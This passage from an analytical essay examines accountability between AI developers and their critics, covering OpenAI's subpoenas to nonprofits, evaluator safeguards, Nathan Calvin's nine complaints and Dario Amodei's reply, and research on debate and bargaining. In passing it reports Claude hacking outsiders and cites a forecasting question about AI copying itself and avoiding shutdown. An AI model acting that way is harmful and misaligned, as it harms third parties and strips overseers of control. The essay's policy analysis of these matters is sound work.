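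Hendrycks told Gizmodo that some organisations had agreed with the letter in private but declined to sign because they feared damaging relationships or losing funding. He has an interest in making support for his letter look larger than it was, and not everyone who stayed away was afraid. The researcher Nathan Lambert, for example, found the text too strong. But if Hendrycks is right about even a few groups, their ties can keep them quiet without an order from any investor, an effect the single-network theory does not account for.

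### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

OpenAI had suspicions about who was behind its critics. In 2025 Elon Musk was suing the company over its plan to change its corporate structure, and OpenAI used the lawsuit to demand documents from nonprofits that had opposed it. At least seven received subpoenas, according to Particle News. Six had no part in the suit, and the seventh had only filed a supporting brief.

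Tyler Johnston learned of his subpoena on the evening of 19 August, when his roommate texted that a man with legal documents was knocking at their door (Field, 2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*). Johnston is the founder and only employee of The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies and had compiled a critical history of OpenAI. Encode's Calvin received two subpoenas, one for his organisation and one for himself (Krietzberg, 2025, *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield*). Encode had sponsored SB 53, which the California legislature was then considering.

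In the subpoenas, OpenAI asked who had funded the groups and requested all communications that mentioned Musk, Meta or Mark Zuckerberg. Some of its requests were much broader. According to The Decoder, Johnston said that OpenAI wanted his communications with journalists, lawmakers, former OpenAI employees and other advocacy groups. He said that if OpenAI had only asked whether Musk funded him, he would happily have answered that Musk did not.

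Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know whether critics who had recently become active were coordinating with Musk, and who was funding their campaigns. He said that using a sheriff's deputy to deliver the papers was standard procedure and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. OpenAI had some reason to ask about funding, since Musk had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015, and it would be relevant to the lawsuit if a competitor were secretly funding a public campaign. But that does not explain why OpenAI needed a nonprofit's correspondence with lawmakers about a safety bill. In *OpenAI #15*, Mowshowitz said he had at first thought the demands covered only supposed links to Musk and Zuckerberg, and he judged OpenAI more harshly after learning how broad they were.

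The groups called the subpoenas intimidation. Encode, The Midas Project and the San Francisco Foundation all denied having taken money from Musk. The foundation had petitioned California's attorney general to block the restructuring. Some OpenAI employees publicly questioned the subpoenas. Calvin said he had objected and refused to hand over the documents. SB 53 became law in September 2025, and OpenAI completed its restructuring in October.

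The case still harmed The Midas Project, because insurers who had read about it refused to cover the group. An organisation with one employee can lose weeks to a legal demand that a large company's lawyers handle as routine. Whether or not OpenAI meant to frighten its critics, any small group considering opposing a developer now has to allow for the risk of similar legal demands and of being refused insurance.

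Both conspiracy theories involve Encode. OpenAI suspected it of working for Musk, and a year later conservative commentators suspected it of working for Anthropic's investors.

### Safeguards

The AI safety field needs donors, former employees of developers and access to developers' models. Rules can limit the harm from each kind of dependence.

| Safeguard | What it would require | Failure it prevents |
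|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure** | Publishing grants, shareholdings, free computing and publicity help | The public mistakes an interested party for a neutral one |
| **Funding limits** | A cap on the share of income from a developer or its major investors | A group keeps quiet for fear of losing one donor |
| **Recusal** | Stepping aside from decisions that affect a recent employer, a spouse's employer or one's own shares | People judge a company whose success would benefit them |
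| **A right to publish** | A contract that lets an evaluator release its conclusions without the developer's consent | A developer buries a bad result |
| **Statutory access** | A law that entitles approved evaluators or a regulator to examine models | A developer shuts out an evaluator that criticised it |

Disclosure is the easiest of these measures and would have prevented most of the argument about Coxon. If he had told Baier that a publicity firm was helping him with interviews, Pirate Wires would have had little to expose. But disclosure doesn't remove an influence, and donor lists can become targets. After seeing OpenAI demand its rivals' funding records, a group may hesitate to publish its own.

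Limits on funding are harder to adopt. For a group with a budget of $2 million, a grant the size of Encode's provides 26% of the budget, so a 20% cap would force the group to find other donors or shrink. Few foundations fund work on catastrophic risk, and several of the largest have ties to an AI company. A strict cap could therefore shrink the field without reducing the companies' own lobbying budgets. Three-year grants would give some of the same protection, because a donor cannot quickly punish a group whose money is already committed.

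Recusal is difficult in such a small field because the people who know most about frontier models have usually worked for a company that makes them. Barring all of them would leave evaluators with too little expertise. A narrower rule could let a former OpenAI employee assess Anthropic's models but make her wait a year or two before assessing OpenAI's. The rule should also cover future jobs, because an evaluator who hopes to work for Anthropic has as much reason to be lenient towards it as one who has just left.

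An evaluator's right to publish has to allow for redacting dangerous information, such as instructions for an attack. The contract could list the permitted grounds for redaction and let the evaluator say publicly when it disagrees with a redaction. METR comes close to this by commenting on redactions, but it does so under agreements that a developer could decline to renew.

Evaluators also need developers to invite them back, and even governments depend on developers' goodwill for access. According to City AM, the Financial Times reported in September 2026 that Britain's AI Security Institute had not received access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, although the British government said the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic. A legal right of access would stop developers from choosing a more agreeable evaluator, provided that the law also stopped them from choosing which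 evaluator to pay. Legislators could do that by charging developers a levy, as New York will to cover its regulator's costs, and having the regulator assign the evaluators.

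## What public exchanges between developers and critics achieve

Until a law gives someone the right to inspect an AI developer, outsiders depend on leaks, what the company volunteers and what it says when a critic challenges it. In one of the fullest such exchanges, in October 2026, Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, posted nine complaints about Anthropic, and Dario Amodei replied to him by name and at length.

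### Calvin's nine points

The exchange began when Politico obtained a leaked copy of Anthropic's confidential draft of a federal AI law. A spokesperson said the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #191* that the company's first explanations only made matters look worse, because it did not seem to understand what it had done wrong. Calvin then asked more broadly what sort of company Anthropic is, and listed nine things that seemed to conflict with its call in September for the whole industry to slow down.

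| | Calvin's point | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anthropic has a team designing its own chips | Set aside |
| 2 | It has made deals for $500 billion of computing | Set aside |
| 3 | Claude now "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks | Set aside |
| 4 | It spends heavily on computing to speed up its own AI research | Set aside |
| 5 | It dropped its promise to slow or stop alone if it could not show that its models were safe | Defended |
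| 6 | It wrote a second, weaker safety framework with nothing binding on models used only inside the company | Defended |
| 7 | It told Congress that a misconfiguration, not misaligned goals, best explained Claude's hacking of outsiders | Conceded |
| 8 | It commented that "you can't do safety from second place" | Conceded |
| 9 | It gave Congress a draft bill that would override state laws and make models hard to block | Conceded |

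The sorting follows Mowshowitz, who summarised the reply and reprinted it.

Amodei called the first four points ordinary business and said they predated his September essay. SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026), published on 5 August, supports him on the timing of the chip plan. But a company can revise an earlier decision that conflicts with what it now asks of everyone.

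Anthropic's share sale filing, published later that month, made these points harder to dismiss. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. Its chip contracts came to about $800 billion, well above Calvin's figure. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz interpreted the core business plan as "closing the loop", which he takes to mean recursive self-improvement, and noted the company's claim that it would lose to its rivals without it. If he read the filing correctly, Calvin's third and fourth points were close to the centre of the dispute about pace, and "ordinary business" was a poor answer to them.

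Amodei defended the fifth and sixth points as necessary for flexibility. That is a reasonable answer to whether the old policy was wise, but it does not help anyone decide whether to rely on the next one. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critic argued that a company has not committed itself to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credited Anthropic with announcing the change openly, but thought that people had relied on the earlier promises and that breaking them would make later cooperation between labs and governments harder.

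Anthropic wrote the second framework to comply with California's SB 53, in addition to its own policy. The state can presumably penalise the company for breaking this framework. If Calvin was right that it is weaker than the policy, Anthropic faces legal penalties only for breaking the easier set of promises.

On the last three points, Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have done better and took responsibility. One of these concessions was easy to make, because the company had already gone back on its letter to Congress before Calvin mentioned it. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei also seemed to think that the right number of such mistakes is not zero. That is true of any organisation that has to act quickly, but it leaves open whether a company should accept mistakes in a draft law it sends to Congress.

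### What the public learned

Amodei answered Calvin's list with his own list of things Anthropic had done for safety that had hurt its business. Parts of his list added to the public record. He wrote that Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but kept them from general release until June, when it had better protection against their use in cyberattacks. In the meantime, it gave them only to selected partners so that those partners could secure their systems. He thought the delay had probably used up a significant part of a several-month lead.

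He also wrote that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one California passed, and had not been "the limiting factor". If correct, this is useful because information about who asked for which cuts to the bill is missing from California's official analysis. The legislators who negotiated the bill could confirm or deny his account, but nobody outside Anthropic can confirm or deny the size of the lead it gave up.

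Amodei concluded that the costly acts far outweighed Calvin's complaints. Weighing the two lists against each other is a fair way to judge a company's character, but it is less useful for judging any single complaint, because holding back a model in February does not improve a bill in October. Mowshowitz also thought that circumstances had forced Anthropic to act in several of the cases on Amodei's list, sometimes in ways the public could not easily see.

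The blogger Scott Alexander had asked developers whether a pause would be desirable if everyone relevant joined it. The second part of Amodei's pacing essay, published on 30 November, left that question open. In it, Amodei again called a pause infeasible and undesirable, for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that safe AI is possible. The first reason no longer applies if those states pause too, so Mowshowitz wanted him to say whether the other two would be enough on their own. Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely, but he did not explain what would persuade it.

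### What changed afterwards

The clearest change concerns the draft bill. Anthropic's June framework, announced with Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would let a strong federal law override state rules on the safety functions that law covered, and critics thought the October draft was too weak to qualify. By 30 November Amodei's position was more favorable to the states than the June framework. He wanted a federal law to be "primarily" a floor, with states free to go further in most areas, and he opposed any weakening of liability.

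An essay is easier to change than a bill, though. In October, Anthony Cimino of Anthropic promised to revise the draft's wording on preemption, to offer proposals on evaluators soon, and to work in the coming months on how a government could adjust the pace of the whole industry. Within about six weeks, the essay addressed the last two subjects in outline. Whether Anthropic keeps its promise on preemption depends on the next text it gives to a congressional office.

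Amodei corrected the eighth point in a footnote, writing that his race to the top still works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. That contradicts the remark about second place, and it matters because Anthropic's case for staying at the frontier depends on how much influence it would lose by slowing down.

Anthropic changed its conduct most on the points that Amodei had set aside. The company put off the first stage of training its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. It also plans to try waiting 14 days after training an advanced model before using it in research on later ones, and it has begun to assess the risks of training and using models internally, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων*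 (2026). Those assessments also bear on Calvin's sixth point. Amodei wants the law to require all developers to wait 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long as Anthropic's trial.

Reports differ on how many staff moved to safety work. InfoCom reports that dozens have already been reassigned and more than 100 will follow, while La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* puts the number already reassigned at more than 100.

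Calvin can't take credit for all of this. Between his post and the essay, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before, and the company said that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Voters had also given Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). That weakens Cimino's argument that a safety law needs the votes of members who want to restrain the states. The case for Calvin's influence is strongest on preemption, where Amodei gave up a feature that Calvin and others had attacked by name. It is weak on the training delay, which probably took more than one critic's post.

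The reply did not satisfy people who want a ban. "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," Congressman Greg Casar wrote of the November essay, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

### What audiences take from a debate

Companies often worry that answering a critic only spreads the criticism. The best-known evidence comes from disputes about established science. *Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions* (Schmid and Betsch, 2019) reports six experiments on vaccination and climate change, with 1,773 participants. Participants encountered a science denier's arguments, and then a defender of the science either didn't reply or gave one of two kinds of rebuttal. Topic rebuttals corrected the facts, while technique rebuttals exposed the denier's rhetorical method, such as demanding that a vaccine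 be perfectly safe.

Participants' attitudes and intentions were damaged most when nobody answered the denier. Both kinds of reply reduced the damage, combining them worked no better than using one, and neither backfired. Because replying did not remove all the damage, Schmid and Betsch advised staying away from such a discussion, but only if that would lead the organisers to cancel it.

The comparison with AI fails in an important respect, because the experimenters knew which side was right about vaccines and could count an audience as better informed when it moved towards the science. Nobody can score a debate about extinction from AI that way. Experts disagree, some critics used to build the models, and each side could cast the other as the deniers. Technique rebuttals are especially risky here. A developer who dismisses a critic as a "doomer", or a critic who dismisses an engineer as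 a sellout, describes the opponent without answering the argument.

Part of the finding probably still applies. An audience that hears a claim and no reply has only the claim to go on, whoever is right. Developers also hold most of the relevant facts, so their silence leaves the audience less able to check a claim than a scientist's silence about vaccines would, because the evidence on vaccines is public.

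At the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not. In a vote before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with Bengio and Tegmark, and in a vote afterwards 64% did. LeCun and Mitchell won under the rules because they had gained three points, although most of the audience still disagreed with them.

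A net shift of three points is a poor measure of how many people changed their minds. It could mean that 3% changed sides and no one else did, or that 15% moved one way and 12% the other. The audience was also self-selected, and a vote cannot show whether the arguments or the speaker's skill persuaded those who moved.

There is some evidence that engaging with an opponent's points helps to win audience votes. Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates*, analysed 108 debates from the American series Intelligence Squared and found that winners tended to take up their opponents' points during the discussion, while losers kept more to their own. This was a correlation, and skilled debaters may simply be better both at engaging with opponents and at winning votes. Still, the finding should reassure an executive who fears that discussing a critic's case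 will make that case look stronger.

Developers and critics are unlikely to convert each other through debate. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, to look for the sources of their disagreement. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other, although the participants were thoughtful, had time, argued in good faith and had no financial stake in the debate.

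They did find questions whose answers would change their estimates. One of the best was whether an evaluator such as METR would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. That is a small result for a lot of work, but it gives both sides specific evidence to look for, which the vote in Toronto did not.

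Experiments with ordinary voters have had mixed results. Santoro and Broockman (2022) paired Democrats and Republicans for video calls. Pairs who described their perfect day came to like the other party's supporters much more, though the effect faded, while pairs who discussed why they supported their own parties showed no change. Fishkin and colleagues (2021) gave more than 500 voters a long weekend of moderated discussion on five national issues, and the participants' views moved closer together. Those voters had no public position to defend, whereas a chief executive and a campaigner both have followers watching for weakness, so at best they resemble the 22 forecasters.

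### Bargaining without the government

Some activists want a concession from a company more than they want a debate. David Baron, a Stanford scholar of business and politics, called this "private politics", meaning pursuing and settling conflicts without relying on law or government. In a 2007 model by Baron and Daniel Diermeier, a campaign consists of a demand, a threatened harm if the company refuses, and a promised reward, such as public praise, if it agrees.

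In its simplest form, a company that cares only about money agrees when

*c* < *h* + *r*

where *c* is the cost of the concession, *h* the expected harm from the campaign and *r* the value of the reward. Say a boycott would cost a developer $50 million in lost customers and recruits, and the activists' praise is worth $10 million. The developer will then accept any demand that costs less than $60 million. A clause in a contract or an extra safety report might qualify. A year without training would cost billions, so no campaign of that size could win it by bargaining, however well the activists argued.

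The inequality applies only at the moment of agreement. Once the activists call off the boycott, *h* falls, and the company has less reason to keep its word unless somebody can detect and punish a breach.

Clothing companies in Bangladesh accepted an agreement of that kind in 2013. Labour groups had already proposed a binding deal on factory safety, but only two companies had signed before the Rana Plaza building collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Within months dozens of brands, and eventually more than 200, signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety with two international union federations. Engineers inspected the factories, and the Accord published their findings. The unions could take a brand to binding arbitration and did so twice, and one of the brands settled in January 2018 for $2.3 million. Donaghey and Reinecke (2018) compared the Accord with the Alliance, a parallel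 scheme of mainly North American retailers that no union had signed, and traced much of the difference between them to the power the Accord gave workers' representatives.

The earlier talks had produced a draft of the Accord, but agreement came only after the collapse made it harder to refuse. Campaigners who want a pause could likewise prepare the text of an agreement, including provisions for inspectors and penalties, before the next incident.

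Dialogue without such powers has a poor record. MSI Integrity, a US nonprofit, spent a decade studying 40 international schemes in which companies and campaign groups set standards together. Its 2020 report *Not Fit-for-Purpose* concluded that the schemes could build trust and start conversations but had not proved effective at holding companies to account or protecting the people those companies affected. A campaign group that sits on a scheme's board lends it credibility and may gain little in return, which is co-optation even if everyone involved is polite and sincere.

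Measures that a company adopts largely for show can later make it more responsive to critics. McDonnell, King and Soule (2015) followed 300 large American companies from 1993 to 2009. Companies that activists targeted often responded defensively, for example by creating a board committee on social issues or publishing reports on their conduct. These measures made it easier for independent monitors to scrutinize the companies, which became more receptive to later challenges. On this evidence, the fact that Anthropic also gains good publicity from embedded evaluators is not enough reason for activists to dismiss them.

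The evaluators still lack the enforcement power that made the Accord work. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors inside banks, but Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator who finds that Anthropic has broken a promise can report it, but any consequences then depend on public anger.

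### What each format can reveal

These findings suggest that the choice of format matters as much as the willingness to talk.

| Format | What it can reveal | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Written reply** | A precise position that others can check and quote later | The writer chooses which points to answer |
| **Moderated debate** | Whether a position holds up under follow-up questions | Fluency wins, and confidential facts stay out |
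| **Private meeting** | Doubts, constraints and possible compromises | Outsiders cannot check what anyone said |
| **Forum with a duty to respond** | Answers to questions that the company would have skipped | The company gives a formal answer with no content |
| **Outside inspection** | Facts that the company has not disclosed | The company limits access or redacts the findings |

A written exchange can correct both sides. In May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under its third level of safeguards without first defining the fourth, although it had promised to do so in its 2023 policy. A spokesperson called that policy "outdated". After publication, Anthropic pointed out that its current policy did contain capability thresholds for the fourth level, and that a marked-up document on its website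 discussed the change. Obsolete added both points, and replied that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests meant to show that a model was nearing a threshold. This narrowed the dispute from whether Anthropic had defined the level at all to whether it had defined it as fully as it promised. A live debate would probably not have narrowed it that far, because someone had to read the marked-up document.

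Nobody can make a company write a public reply to its critics. On 12 September 2026 the congressman Ted Lieu asked Amodei on X to certify that Anthropic could shut down its models and agents, and would still be able to do so later. His colleague Ro Khanna asked for Amodei's own estimate of the probability of doom, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). Both questions could be answered briefly. At a congressional hearing an executive would have to refuse aloud, but on X he can ignore them without anyone noticing.

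When US agencies write regulations, they must respond to significant comments from the public, and a court can strike down a rule if they don't. A legislature could require something similar of AI developers, for instance by having them publish answers to the main objections before they release a frontier model. The risk is that these answers would be boilerplate. The British government responds to every parliamentary petition that attracts 10,000 signatures, but the response often restates existing policy. The American duty works better because a judge can decide that an answer was inadequate.

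Anthropic's listing has created another forum, since shareholders can question a company's leaders at its annual meeting. They would have little power to act on the answers because, by Mowshowitz's account of the filing, the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely through a special class of share.

Inspection gives outsiders the most direct view of the facts, but the company decides how much they see. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised evaluators the same access as an employee. In his review of the November essay, Mowshowitz reported that neither had fully delivered it, because even a company with nothing shameful to hide has trade secrets. He still thought the labs were doing something good by letting evaluators in.

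A private meeting is most useful as a step towards one of the other formats. Calvin and Amodei could have settled in an hour which clauses of the draft bill Anthropic would give up, but the company would then have needed to publish the result.

### Telling an answer from a performance

Executives can sound candid without revealing much. A reply is more informative when it would have been awkward for a company that was only pretending to be candid. For example, a reader might start out thinking that a company is equally likely to be candid or pretending. Almost any company will say that it takes criticism seriously, perhaps 95% of the candid ones and 90% of the pretenders, so this statement raises the reader's estimate that the company is candid only from 50% to 51%. If 60% of candid companies but only 10% of pretenders would release the logs of an incident, seeing the logs raises the estimate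 to 86%.

Five tests follow from this and from the failures of the various formats.

1. **A specific claim addressed.** The reply takes up what the critic said, in terms the critic would accept.
2. **Evidence released.** It includes something that outsiders can check and did not already have.
3. **An error conceded.** It identifies what went wrong, preferably before anyone else has proved it.
4. **A dated commitment.** It says what the company will do and by when.
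5. **A named consequence.** It says what will happen if the company fails, and who will decide that it has.

A developer can make a generous concession in public without answering the critic's complaint. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker complained that the warnings of Anthropic's Dario Amodei had fuelled a backlash against AI. Amodei denied that his messaging was mainly negative, but said the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered on their promises to benefit the world. This was a real concession, but to a criticism he had chosen himself rather than to Baker's. David Sacks objected that Amodei had not addressed Baker's account of something Amodei had said, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026).

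The Calvin exchange can be compared with the case of the March 2026 marchers, who asked OpenAI's Sam Altman to promise a pause if every other major lab did the same. By July, neither OpenAI nor the other companies had directly answered.

| Test | Amodei's reply to Calvin | OpenAI and the marchers |
|---|---|---|
| **Specific claim addressed** | Yes for five points; the other four got one general answer | No |
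| **Evidence released** | Some, such as the dates for Mythos; other claims rest on his word | No |
| **Error conceded** | Yes, on three points, one of which Anthropic had already corrected | No |
| **Dated commitment** | None in Mowshowitz's summary; some followed on 30 November | No |
| **Named consequence** | None in Mowshowitz's summary | No |

Amodei's reply was much better than silence, though only about half of a full answer. OpenAI's silence left the marchers unable to tell whether the company thought a conditional pause unwise, its lawyers had warned against promising one, or nobody senior had considered the request. The marchers would need to respond differently in each case.

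The tests measure whether a developer answers its critics, but a developer can change its conduct without answering them. In July, OpenAI endorsed its employees' call for a way to slow AI down, and in September Altman supported Amodei's plan, though the company had not answered the protesters outside its offices. A critic who cares only about results might prefer this to a courteous letter. But a company that changes course without explaining why can reverse itself without explanation too, and critics will have no stated reasons to hold it to.

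The fifth test is the hardest for any developer to pass alone. Amodei seems to accept this, since he wrote in November that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. A company could still go further than Anthropic has. For example, it could announce that if it used a new model for AI research before the 14 days were up, it would disclose the breach within a week and stop using the model until an outside evaluator agreed it could resume.
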